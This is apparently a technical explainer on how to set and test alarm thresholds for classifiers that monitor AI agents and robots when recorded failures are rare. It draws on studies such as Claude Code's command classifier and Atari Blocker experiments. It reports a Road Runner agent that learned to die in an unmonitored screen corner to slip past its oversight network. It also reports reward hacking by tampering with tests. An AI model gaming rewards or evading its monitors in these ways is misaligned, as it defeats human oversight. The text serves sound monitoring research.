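In a version of the game *FlappyBird*, the agent could ask the overseer for help whenever the classifier flagged a state. An agent that never asked scored −319 and one that always asked scored 13. With a classifier trained on corrections, the agent asked 21% of the time and scored −147, so it still made many mistakes that lowered its score.

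The method can also get the share of blind spots wrong. In one test, the training data came from a lenient overseer's demonstrations, which seldom showed the agent's worst mistakes. The agent asked for help only 5% of the time and scored −373, worse than the −316 of an agent that never asked. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that their classifiers give mistakes and unnecessary questions equal weight, and suggest changing the threshold where mistakes are more harmful than unnecessary questions.

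### Fixing the false-negative rate

A third approach is to decide what share of dangerous steps the classifier may miss, then lower the threshold until it meets that limit on held-out failures. Only the order of the scores matters, so they don't need to be calibrated. A change in the base rate doesn't affect the share missed, as long as the failures themselves look the same.

If the limit on the false-negative rate is 5%, choosing the threshold that misses 5% of the held-out failures does not reliably meet it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this approach on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with about 500 examples of the class whose errors mattered more. Only about half of the thresholds had a true error rate below 5% for that class, and cross-validation did no better.

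A safer method uses the ranks of the scores. Suppose an engineer has n held-out failures and sets the threshold at the lowest of their scores, so that all n raise an alarm. If the next failure comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The classifier misses it only if it takes the lowest place, which has a chance of

1 / (n + 1).

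If the alarm threshold is set at the k-th lowest score among n known failures, the chance of missing a new failure is k / (n + 1). To keep that chance at or below ε, the engineer needs at least 1/ε − 1 known failures, which is 19 for a limit of 5%.

This is a simple case of *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that use ranks to provide guarantees. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses it to tune warning systems for robots. The paper's driving system predicts where nearby cars will be and warns if one is likely to come too close. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples from drives in Boston and Singapore, its false-negative rate was within one or two percentage points of the target, and its false-positive rate was well below 1%. For a robot that picks up objects, a 5% limit on missed failures led to false alarms on 11% of successful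 grasps, while a 10% limit led to false alarms on 4%.

The guarantee holds no matter how bad the classifier is. When Luo and colleagues replaced the grasping scores with random numbers, the false-negative rate stayed within the limit, but the system raised false alarms on 90% to 95% of successful grasps.

Having too few failures has a similar effect. The paper proves that a system that relies only on ranks cannot have a false-positive rate below 1 − (n + 1)ε, where n is the number of failures and ε is the limit on the false-negative rate. With ten failures and a limit of 1%, that is 89%. The lowest threshold the data supports misses one failure in 11, and reaching one in 100 requires raising an alarm at random 89% of the time.

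Setting failures aside for the threshold also leaves fewer for training. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) avoids this by using a classifier simple enough that the same 25 unsafe runs can serve for both training and setting the threshold. Its lowest possible limit on the false-negative rate is 1/26, or 3.8%. The paper's comparison methods used only ten runs for the threshold, so their lowest possible limit was 1/11, or 9.1%.

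### From an average to a stated confidence

The conformal guarantee is an average over the sets of held-out failures the engineer might have drawn, so the false-negative rate at one particular threshold can be much higher. If the true rate at some threshold is ε, the chance that n independent failures all score above it is (1 − ε)ⁿ. When the threshold is set at the lowest score among 19 failures, the chance that the true rate exceeds 5% is therefore 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%.

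Tong and colleagues control this chance directly. Their method is named after the statisticians Neyman and Pearson, who studied how to limit one kind of error while minimising the other. To keep the chance of exceeding ε at or below δ, the engineer needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε).

The table gives the smallest number of held-out failures for each kind of guarantee.

| Limit on the false-negative rate | Average guarantee | 95% confidence |
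|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

At these minimum numbers, the threshold must be set at the score of the lowest-scoring failure, so one failure with an unusually low score can cause many false alarms. More failures allow a higher threshold. With 100 held-out failures and a 5% limit, the threshold can be the fifth-lowest score under the average guarantee, but only the second-lowest under the 95% guarantee.

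Luo and colleagues overstate how many more failures a high-confidence guarantee needs than an average guarantee. They write that the number is proportional to 1/ε², and the general-purpose bound they use gives about 600 for a 5% limit on the miss rate. The exact calculation gives 59, about three times the 19 needed for an average guarantee. They are right that catching 30 out of 30 failures cannot establish a miss rate below 5% with high confidence, since a classifier that misses 5% would catch all 30 about 21% of the time.

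The paper argues that the average guarantee suits an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one potential collision. A company with a large fleet has more reason to worry that many misses could happen together. In 100 random splits of a second driving data set, the variance of the false-negative rate was 0.0014 at a target of 6%. The paper calls this very low, but it is a standard deviation of nearly four percentage points, which is large compared with the target. With about 50 failures in each half of the data, chance alone would produce about that much variation, so it isn't evidence that misses cluster.

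The million-step log supports only weak guarantees about the false-negative rate. If the engineer trains on 50 of the dangerous steps and uses the other 50 to set the threshold, the lowest upper limit she can guarantee on that rate with 95% confidence is 5.8%, assuming the steps are independent. If all 100 steps come from five crashes, the lowest limit is 17% on average and 45% with 95% confidence, even if she uses all five crashes to set the threshold and leaves none for training.

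### When the agent changes its behaviour

The rank argument assumes that the held-out failures and the next failure are *exchangeable*, meaning they are equally likely to have occurred in any order. This is a weaker assumption than independence. Moments from the same drive are related, but each can still be exchangeable with a set of moments from other drives.

A learning agent breaks the assumption because it stops making some mistakes sooner than others. Suppose a robot's failures are 90 forward falls and 10 backward ones, and the threshold catches every forward fall but only half of the backward falls, so the false-negative rate is 5%. If the robot then stops falling forward, only backward falls remain and the rate rises to 50%, although neither the classifier nor the threshold has changed.

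*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested a threshold on a robot controller that replans more often when its predictions disagree. The researchers set the threshold so that 10% of disagreement scores should exceed it. On ordinary runs, 15.6% did. When the controller adapted its own planning schedule, the figure rose to 33.3%, because it replanned more often in uncertain states. The paper therefore claims to guarantee the 10% rate only when the monitor does not influence the robot.

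Thresholds can also fail when test data differ from calibration data for other reasons. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) studied monitors for language-model agents and certified a threshold for a false-positive rate below 10%. On the test data, the threshold produced false alarms on 14 of 75 safe cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test data had come from the same source, the chance of that many false alarms would have been about 0.2%. Resetting the threshold on labeled cases from the new source can restore a guarantee. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) did this for a system that flags unsupported citations, but people then had more citations to review.

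### Certified thresholds in 2026

Recent systems often set no threshold if the data cannot support one. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests each candidate threshold for a robot's failure alarm against limits on both misses and false alarms, and the method abstains if no threshold passes. An alarm counts as a hit only if it comes no later than the failure.

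The alternative to refusing is to block everything. Ray asked 23 language models to judge 132 instructions, 35 of which were violations, and used half of the instructions at a time to set the threshold. With at most 18 violations in each half, the lowest limit on the share of missed violations that doesn't require blocking everything is 1/19, or 5.3%. A limit of 5% therefore made every model block everything. At a limit of 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the permitted instructions.

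These limits apply to one decision at a time, but an agent makes many. Ray proves that dividing the limit by the number of steps in an episode keeps the whole episode within the original limit. A 5% limit over 20 steps becomes 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 failures. Setting the threshold on whole episodes avoids the division.

*When accuracy hides risk* (2026) tested rules for confirming that a surgeon has a clear enough view to proceed safely. The standard rule wrongly confirmed eight of the 39 videos where experts disagreed, while the certified rule wrongly confirmed two. But the certified rule gave a timely confirmation in only four of the 62 cases that called for one.

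Some certificates bound the share of dismissed cases that are dangerous rather than the false-negative rate. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) trained a network to dismiss mammograms that no radiologist needs to read. On Canadian data, it dismissed 19.7% of 4,797 test cases, and the researchers had 99% confidence that at most 0.70% of the dismissed cases were cancers. That bound corresponds to one missed cancer among the 119 in the test. With so few cancers, the upper bound on the false-negative rate at the same confidence is over 5%. In the million-step log, a program that never raises an alarm would miss every dangerous step but still get a bound of about 0.013% on the share of passed steps that are dangerous.

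The study also shows that 30 positives are too few to set a high-sensitivity threshold reliably. Shafie and colleagues used about 30 cancers to choose a threshold that should catch 98%. With 30 cases, the threshold has to catch all of them, and by the rank argument it will then catch 30 out of 31 new cancers on average, or 96.8%. In the test, their network met the 98% target, but a network trained with plain cross-entropy did not.

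In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) certify training data by ranking an agent's recorded runs with a learned safety score. They use 200 labelled runs to find a cut-off above which at most 25% of runs are unsafe, with 90% confidence. The method starts with the strictest cut-off and loosens it until one fails a statistical test. It certified a selection on four of 15 tasks. The certificate does not cover the behaviour of an agent trained on the selected runs.

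### What 52 dangerous actions can show

Having few recorded failures also makes it hard to check a threshold already in use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports tests of the classifier that checks the programming agent's commands. The classifier is a language model that follows written instructions, including more than 20 default rules about what to block. Because it can do this without having to learn danger from a small set of recorded failures, their scarcity limits its testing more than its training.

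The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is told to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same information before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on real commands from its employees' sessions, real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real commands | Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | Misses, 1,000 artificial data leaks |
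|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only clear actions that the first has flagged, so it removes false alarms and adds misses. At these rates, it would remove about 81,000 false alarms from the million-step log and add about ten misses. It is worth having if a miss is less than about 7,800 times as bad as a false alarm. At the ratio of 10,000 used earlier, the first stage alone would be better. A false alarm does fairly little harm in Claude Code, since the agent usually finds another way after one retry.

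That break-even point is very uncertain, because it depends on a miss rate of 17% measured from only 52 actions, nine of which were missed. The *95% confidence interval*, a range from a method that includes the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples, runs from roughly 8% to 30%. If the true rate were 8%, nine or more misses would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 30%, nine or fewer would be about as unlikely. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side would take about 220 actions. The false-positive rate is much more certain, at 0.3% to 0.5%, if the 10,000 commands are independent.

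The 6.6% for the first stage also doesn't match a whole number of misses out of 52, because three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs.

A perfect result would still leave doubt. If a classifier misses none of n failures, the 95% upper limit on its false-negative rate is approximately

3 / n.

If a classifier misses none of n failures, the 95% upper limit on its true miss rate p is about 3/n. This *rule of three* holds because (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of seeing no misses, falls to 5% when p × n is about 3. If the classifier had caught all 52 actions, its true miss rate could still have been nearly 6%. With 20 held-out failures and no misses, the limit is about 15%.

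The interval accounts only for chance, not for how the 52 actions were selected and used. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to help decide what information the classifier should receive. The measured false-negative rates may therefore be too low for new actions.

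In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history.

### How many different commands?

In the larger test that Anthropic reported in August 2026, the classifier blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands and human testers blocked 13.6%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

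The classifier's false-negative rate of 11% comes from 1,053 testers who each saw one dangerous command, and Anthropic does not state how many different commands there were. If all 1,053 cases were independent, the interval would be about 9% to 13%. If there were only 20 different commands, each shown to about 53 testers, and the classifier always made the same decision on the same command, the result would amount to two misses out of 20, with an interval of 1% to 32%. Differences between sessions would make the repeats somewhat more informative than this assumes. Even a 32% miss rate would be far below the testers' 86%, so the finding that the classifier misses fewer dangerous commands than people do is more secure than the 11% estimate.

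The August figure is also no evidence that the classifier had improved since March, because 11% lies well within the earlier interval and the two tests used different kinds of action. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, provided better evidence of improvement by inserting artificial attacks into coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks from a set that Anthropic never had access to, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed.

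### When the label depends on an unstated rule

An independent test found a much higher false-negative rate. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Its classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions that exceeded the permitted scope, or 54%, with an interval of 33% to 74%. It also blocked 19 of 52 permitted actions.

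The classifier's decisions varied from run to run. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions twice more, it missed 10 the first time and 16 the second. Repeating the test shows this variation, but it adds no new dangerous actions, so it cannot replace a larger sample.

Most of the misses depended on information the classifier did not have. Across Claude Code and two similar products, 132 of 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old files without saying that it could delete only the user's own. A forbidden deletion could therefore look the same to the classifier as a permitted one, in which case no threshold could separate them.

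A stronger model refused to answer every time the second stage consulted it. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so the model missed only one of the 24 actions, but false alarms on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

Adding the missing rule to each request worked better. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Code's misses on the same 24 actions fell from 16 to two, and its false-positive rate fell from 42% to 2%. The false-negative rate was then 8%, with an interval of 1% to 27%.

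## Failure types that the training data barely contain

A false-negative rate is calculated over all the failures in a test set, so it depends mostly on the common types. Suppose the 100 dangerous steps in the million-step log are independent failures of three types, and the classifier misses each type at a different rate.

| Failure type | Failures | Share missed | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|
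| A | 80 | 2% | 1.6 |
| B | 15 | 20% | 3 |
| C | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| All | 100 | 9.6% | 9.6 |

The classifier catches about nine failures in ten overall but none of type C, and an engineer who sees only the pooled miss rate of 9.6% can't tell. If retraining halved the misses on types A and B, the pooled rate would fall to 7.3%, but the classifier would still miss every type C failure.

Separate miss rates for each type would expose the problem, because five misses out of five are strong evidence of a high miss rate. Good performance on a rare type is much harder to establish. If the classifier had caught all five type C failures, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate for that type would still be 45%. The limit would be 18% if it had caught all 15 type B failures, and 3.7% if it had caught all 80 type A failures.

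### When the mix of types changes

The pooled rate applies only to the mix of failures in the test. If a, b and c are the shares of the three types,

pooled rate = 0.02a + 0.20b + 1.00c.

The pooled miss rate rises if the agent learns to avoid the common type, as with the robot that stopped falling forward. If nine tenths of the type A failures disappear, the rate reaches 29%, but the agent is safer because the expected number of misses falls from 9.6 to 8.2. Moving the agent to a setting where type C is common, however, is harmful. If type C makes up half of 100 failures and the other types keep their relative proportions, the classifier misses 52.

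An engineer who knows the rate for each type can recalculate the pooled rate for any mix, as long as failures of each type still look the same. *ProME* (2026), a paper on classifiers that must work for every group, calls a change in proportions alone *subpopulation shift*. The change is more dangerous when the agent gains something by getting past the classifier, as it did in one of the games Saunders and colleagues studied.

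### Training a network to block catastrophes

Saunders and colleagues wanted agents to learn Atari games without a single catastrophe. They chose catastrophes that an agent could avoid at the last moment, so an overseer needed to recognise danger but not to play well. In *Pong*, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. In *Space Invaders*, it was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers, and in *Road Runner*, it was losing a life on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote.

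1. *Human oversight.* For about four and a half hours, a researcher watched a new agent play a slowed-down game. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the overseer blocked it, substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The system recorded every state and action with the overseer's decision.
2. *Training the Blocker.* The researchers trained a small image network to predict the overseer's decisions from the screen and the proposed action. In *Space Invaders* and *Road Runner*, they gave dangerous and safe examples equal total weight. They then chose an alarm threshold meant to produce no misses, at the price of more false alarms.
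3. *Automatic oversight.* The Blocker took over, and the game ran at full speed for 12 to 24 hours.

In *Pong*, the Blocker was trained on about 20,000 observations, of which about 120 were catastrophic. It stopped every catastrophe while the agent mastered the game, and every catastrophe by agents it had not seen in training, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The zone is a fixed strip of the screen, so all the catastrophes look similar and form a single failure type.

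*Space Invaders* has three barriers. After the overseer blocked the agent's shots at the left one, the agent stayed to the left of it and for many episodes never went under the other two, so shots at those two were missing from the data. Saunders and colleagues estimated that an overseer would need 70 hours to record shots at all three, so they instead started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

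### A new way to die in Road Runner

In *Road Runner*, the catastrophes were more varied and the agent could gain points by causing them. Dying at the right moment makes the game repeat part of the first level, where an agent can score higher than on the second.

An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths stayed rare apart from a few spikes. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, which was to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. This position looks unlike the others in the game, and the Blocker did not intervene. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

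The agent defeated the Blocker through random exploration, without needing to understand it. It tried many ways of dying, and the game rewarded whichever one the Blocker missed. Saunders and colleagues compare this to a random search for *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that fool a classifier. In the three-type log, an agent rewarded for failing would learn to stop attempting types A and B and repeat type C. Type C, which made up 5% of the recorded failures, could then make up nearly all the later ones, with a false-negative rate close to 100%. Testing on failures recorded before the agent found the gap would not reveal this.

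The researchers searched the 20,000 training frames for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the network. Deaths per frame fell from 0.002 to 0.0001.

The experiment therefore suggests two causes, an unfamiliar type of failure and wrong labels, but does not separate their effects. Saunders and colleagues only presume that the unusual position fooled the network. They report changing only the labels, so the labelling mistakes probably contributed to most of the deaths. Some of the wrong labels may have been on frames near the top of the screen, or cleaner labels may have helped the network generalise to places it had not seen. The improved Blocker still allowed about 100 deaths per million frames.

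### Why a few wrong labels do so much damage

When positives are rare, a large share of them can be mistakes even if the overseer is careful. If the overseer of the *Pong* agent wrongly blocked one safe frame in 1,000, that would add 20 false positives to the 120 real ones. In the million-step log, wrongly labelling one safe step in 10,000 as dangerous would add 100 false positives, and half of all the positives would then be wrong.

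Mislabeling a few dangerous steps as safe can also remove a substantial share of the evidence about danger. If ten of the log's dangerous steps are labeled safe, only 0.001% of all labels are wrong, but the classifier loses a tenth of its evidence about danger. For type C, one such error removes a fifth of the evidence.

Balanced class weights make it more harmful to mislabel an ordinary step as dangerous, because that step then counts thousands of times as much as an identical, correctly labelled one. A threshold set to catch every step labelled dangerous is also fragile, because one mislabelled harmless step can lower it until the blocker stops almost everything.

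Wrong labels in the test set can also hide misses, as unreported tornadoes may have done for Finley.

There are so few positives that a person can recheck them all, but finding dangerous steps among the negatives takes more work. For the final Blockers in *Space Invaders* and *Road Runner*, Saunders and colleagues reviewed whole episodes and also looked for frames where the network's prediction differed from the label. Checking these frames finds labeling mistakes quickly, but it misses any that the network has learned to reproduce.

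### Hidden subtypes in medical images

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call unrecognised subtypes within a class *hidden stratification*. To measure their effect, they had a radiologist sort medical images by subtype and then tested existing classifiers on each group.

One network detected hip fractures in X-rays with an area under the ROC curve of 0.994. The table gives its false-negative rate for some of the fracture subtypes. These overlap because some describe a fracture's location and others describe its appearance.

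| Type of fracture | Number | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 1.9% |
| Pertrochanteric (below the neck of the thigh bone) | 319 | 0.3% |
| Cervical (through the neck) | 81 | 8.9% |
| Moderately displaced | 192 | 0% |
| Subtle | 38 | 10.0% |

Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but about seven of the 12 misses.

A more worrying case concerned *pneumothorax*, in which air outside the lung makes it collapse. A network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays detected it with an ROC area of 0.87. The area was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. A drain is the usual treatment, so the network did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger, than on those whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The overall figure looked good because 80% of the positives in the test set had drains.

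How hard a type of failure is to detect depends on its appearance and the quality of its labels as well as on the number of examples. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, images containing metal hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal class, yet the classifier detected them with an ROC area of 0.98. Degenerative joint disease made up 43% but had the lowest ROC area, 0.76. Its signs are subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of these images as abnormal.

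### Reporting the miss rate by type

One remedy is to test each failure type separately. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes reporting results for each subset of the test data as an important requirement for US Food and Drug Administration approval.

Evaluators must first choose which groups to compare, and that choice can determine whether they see the problem. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* tested classifiers for retinopathy, an eye disease. The false-negative rate differed by 3% between the sexes but by 43% between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80. Hospital records also leave out many features that make an image hard to classify, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out.

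Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find the subtypes. Experts can list them in advance but may leave out an important one. Experts can also look for patterns in the classifier's mistakes. A radiologist noticed the chest drains this way, but a rare subtype may produce too few mistakes to form a pattern. Finally, an algorithm can cluster the images by the network's internal features. This worked for the drains, which appeared in 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few, but it barely separated the subtypes on the bone X-rays.

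Even with a correct list of failure types, measuring the miss rate for each type requires many failures. Establishing a miss rate below 10% with 95% confidence takes at least 29 held-out failures, so doing this for each of ten types takes at least 290, almost three times as many as the whole log contains.

### Training for the worst type

*Worst-group training* tries to reduce the misses on rare types by replacing the average loss with a different target. The best-known version, Group Distributionally Robust Optimization or Group DRO, minimises

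the largest value of λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + … + λ_G L_G,

where L_g is the average loss on group g and the weights λ are non-negative and add up to 1. The largest value always comes from putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains that the classifier is therefore prepared for any future mix of the same groups.

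Group DRO can greatly improve accuracy in the worst group. In a test on predicting income, *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy of 8% with ordinary training, 56% with Group DRO and 61% with its own variant.

The method makes a danger classifier less well calibrated. Suppose training on the million-step log ends up giving equal total weight to the safe steps and to each of the three failure types. Each type A failure then counts about 12,500 times as much as a safe step, and each type C failure about 200,000 times. As with class weights, this inflates the scores. A step with a true danger of 0.0001 scores about 0.56 if the danger is of type A and about 0.95 if it is of type C, so no single odds correction can fix both scores.

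The method also requires group labels for the training examples, or at least good approximations, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes. Like class weights, it has little effect on a network that has memorised its training data. It protects against changes in the groups' proportions but not against changes within a group. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one method had slightly better worst-group accuracy than the paper's own on a set of celebrity photographs, but its accuracy on the minority group fell by about 34.7% when that group was made up of different images.

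Five type C failures may be too few to represent their type, so a classifier can fit all five and still miss a sixth. If the training data contain no failures of a type, the training loss doesn't penalise the classifier for missing that type.

### Anomaly detection for unseen types

*Anomaly detection* needs no examples of failure. A detector learns what ordinary steps look like and raises an alarm when a new one is too different. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, applied this to a language-model agent that handles customer requests. They took the agent's internal activations h at each step and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each of their d dimensions over successful runs. The anomaly score of a step is

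z = √(sum of ((h − μ) / σ)² over all dimensions / d),

and the score of a run is its highest z.

The detector ranked failed runs above successful ones 79% of the time. Many failed runs differ from successful ones in obvious ways, such as taking more steps, and ranking runs by number of steps alone achieved 72%. On runs without any tool error, the detector's figure fell to 62% (interval 52% to 72%). Naagarajan and Streif set the alarm threshold so that 10% of successful runs exceed it. If one run in 10,000 failed, only 0.1% of the alarms at that threshold would be real failures, even if the detector caught every failure. They recommend using the detector to decide which runs a person should review first.

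Anomaly detection treats "unusual" as a substitute for "dangerous", but an unusual situation can be safe. *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for robots, uses recorded failures because a general-purpose robot often meets new tasks that it can do well. A dangerous situation can also look ordinary. The corner of the screen in *Road Runner* might well have triggered an anomaly alarm, but a subtle hip fracture probably would not.

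Engineers can combine the two approaches by training an anomaly detector on the few failures they have as well as on normal data. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, found that this can make other failures harder to detect. They compared detectors trained only on normal data with versions that also learned from one labelled type of anomaly, and measured the share of each type caught at a fixed false-positive rate.

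In data on misuse of mobile radio frequencies, training with labelled examples of one anomaly type raised the share caught from almost zero to over 93% for that type and a similar one, but lowered it by more than 50% for two dissimilar types. Detection of other types suffered most when the labelled anomalies looked like normal data, and stayed roughly the same or improved when they looked very different from it. This is a problem for danger classifiers, because the moments before a crash often look much like safe driving.

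Later work supports the finding. In *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024), a classifier whose only training anomalies were blue digits had an ROC area of 0.75 on anomalies of all colours, compared with 0.98 for a method that used no labelled anomalies. *ADBench* (2022), a large comparison of detectors, found that labels helped when anomalies formed clusters, but that for three other kinds of anomaly, most methods that used labels did worse than the best method without them. Oversampling can make the problem worse. According to *AnoOnly* (2023), repeating the labelled anomalies made its detector overfit to them and become worse at finding unseen types.

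Running an anomaly detector alongside the danger classifier, as a separate alarm, avoids this interference, but the false alarms of the two add up. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) similarly combines separate detectors, one for erratic movements and one for steady movements that do not advance the task, and acknowledges that these categories may not cover every failure.

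### Safety classifiers on types they have not seen

The cleanest way to test a classifier on an unseen failure type is to remove that type from its training data. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) removed four randomly chosen topics from the training data of a small classifier for harmful requests to language models, retrained it and tested it on those topics. The false-negative rates in the table are calculated from the paper's F1 scores, assuming that every test request on these topics is harmful.

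| Topic | F1 with topic in training | F1 without it | Implied false-negative rate with it | Implied rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 23% | 55% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 18% | 20% |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 | 2% | 2% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 3% | 0% |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the classifier has learned general signs of harm, but at least one of the results has a simpler explanation. The training data still contained another topic about causing harm through misinformation, so "false or misleading information" was hardly a new failure type. None of the remaining topics was as similar to copyright, and the classifier missed more than half of the copyright failures.

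*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by overwriting the code that grades it. One of the best detectors, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, classified 93% of all cases correctly, but only 67% of those that involved tampering with the test environment. Only 43 of about 5,000 cases involved such tampering, so getting them all right would have raised the detector's overall accuracy by just 0.3 percentage points.

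They also trained a smaller model on five of six data sources and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each source. Training improved the ROC area on five of the held-out sources, in one case from 0.75 to 0.98, but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.73 on the other. The average log loss rose from 0.55 to 1.37 because the trained model made some of its mistakes with much greater confidence.

Tests on new benchmarks change the wording and format as well as the failure type, and the results are often worse. In *OSGuard* (2026), a guardrail trained for agents that operate computers missed 79% of a set of unsafe computer actions, while a general-purpose model with written instructions missed 52%. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examined classifiers that use a language model's internal activations. Their accuracy was above 98% on familiar data but fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar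 data.

In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026), training an existing safety model on the new benchmark cut the share of unsafe cases it missed there from 53% to 10%. On a different benchmark, the share fell from 68% to 22%. But overall accuracy on that second benchmark rose only from 59.4% to 61.7%, so the retrained model must also have raised many more false alarms.

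## Ways to obtain more evidence about failures

An engineer who needs more failures can keep watching the agent until they happen. Saunders and colleagues give a formula for how long this takes a human overseer:

time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For the *Pong* Blocker, the overseer spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the training set held 120 catastrophes, which works out to a little over four hours of oversight. But after about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and only one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. Collecting 120 catastrophes from that agent would take about 110 days without a break, or most of a year of eight-hour days. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player can walk off ledges, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge.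 Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing it would take at least a year.

The best quantity to reduce is the number of observations per catastrophe. Faster labelling would gain little, because people need at least a tenth of a second per observation. The engineer also can't safely cut the number of catastrophes, because by Wang's theorem the error shrinks only with the square root of that number. An overseer could rest while the agent is somewhere familiar, but then the program that decides when to call the overseer back must never miss a new danger. Agents that learn faster can make the problem worse, because they stop producing failures sooner.

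### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

An agent that rarely fails now probably failed often earlier in training, and the training log may already contain those failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) use these earlier failures to test the finished agent. They call this the *continuation approach* and tried it on a simulated racing car, which fails if it hits a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which fails if it falls over.

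1. During training, the system records the starting conditions x of each episode (the shape of the track or the humanoid's pose), a description θ of the agent at that moment, and whether the agent failed. The description includes how far training had progressed and how much random noise the system was adding to the agent's actions.
2. The engineer discards the earliest episodes, in which the agent fails very often. For the humanoid, this leaves the last 200,000 of roughly 275,000.
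3. A neural network learns to predict failure from x and θ, using the cross-entropy loss. Its score for the finished agent is f(x).
4. To find a failure, a program draws many starting conditions at random (10,000 for the humanoid) and runs the agent only on the one with the highest score. It repeats this until the agent fails.
5. To estimate the failure rate, the program draws starting conditions at random, keeps each one with probability √f(x), and runs the agent on those it keeps.

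Step 5 favours dangerous starting conditions, so the raw share of failures is too high. The program corrects it by *importance sampling*, which gives less weight to the conditions it has over-sampled:

failure rate ≈ (average of √f over all starting conditions) × (average of C / √f over the test runs),

where C is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it did not. Uesato and colleagues prove that sampling in proportion to √f gives the most precise estimate when f is exact. The square root appears because the same start can end well or badly, and the standard deviation of a rare yes-or-no outcome is about the square root of its probability.

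For example, suppose the robot whose danger is 0.009 near obstacles and 0.00001 on open floor starts 1% of its episodes near an obstacle. With exact scores, 23% of the test runs start there, and about one run in 480 fails, compared with one in 10,000 in random testing. Each failure near an obstacle then counts as 0.043 of a failure, and each one on open floor counts as 1.3. The estimate is still right on average, and it needs about one-sixth as many runs as random testing for the same precision.

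### How many test runs this saves

The table gives the results for the two simulated agents. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five trained agents.

| | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, guided by f | 5 | 33 |
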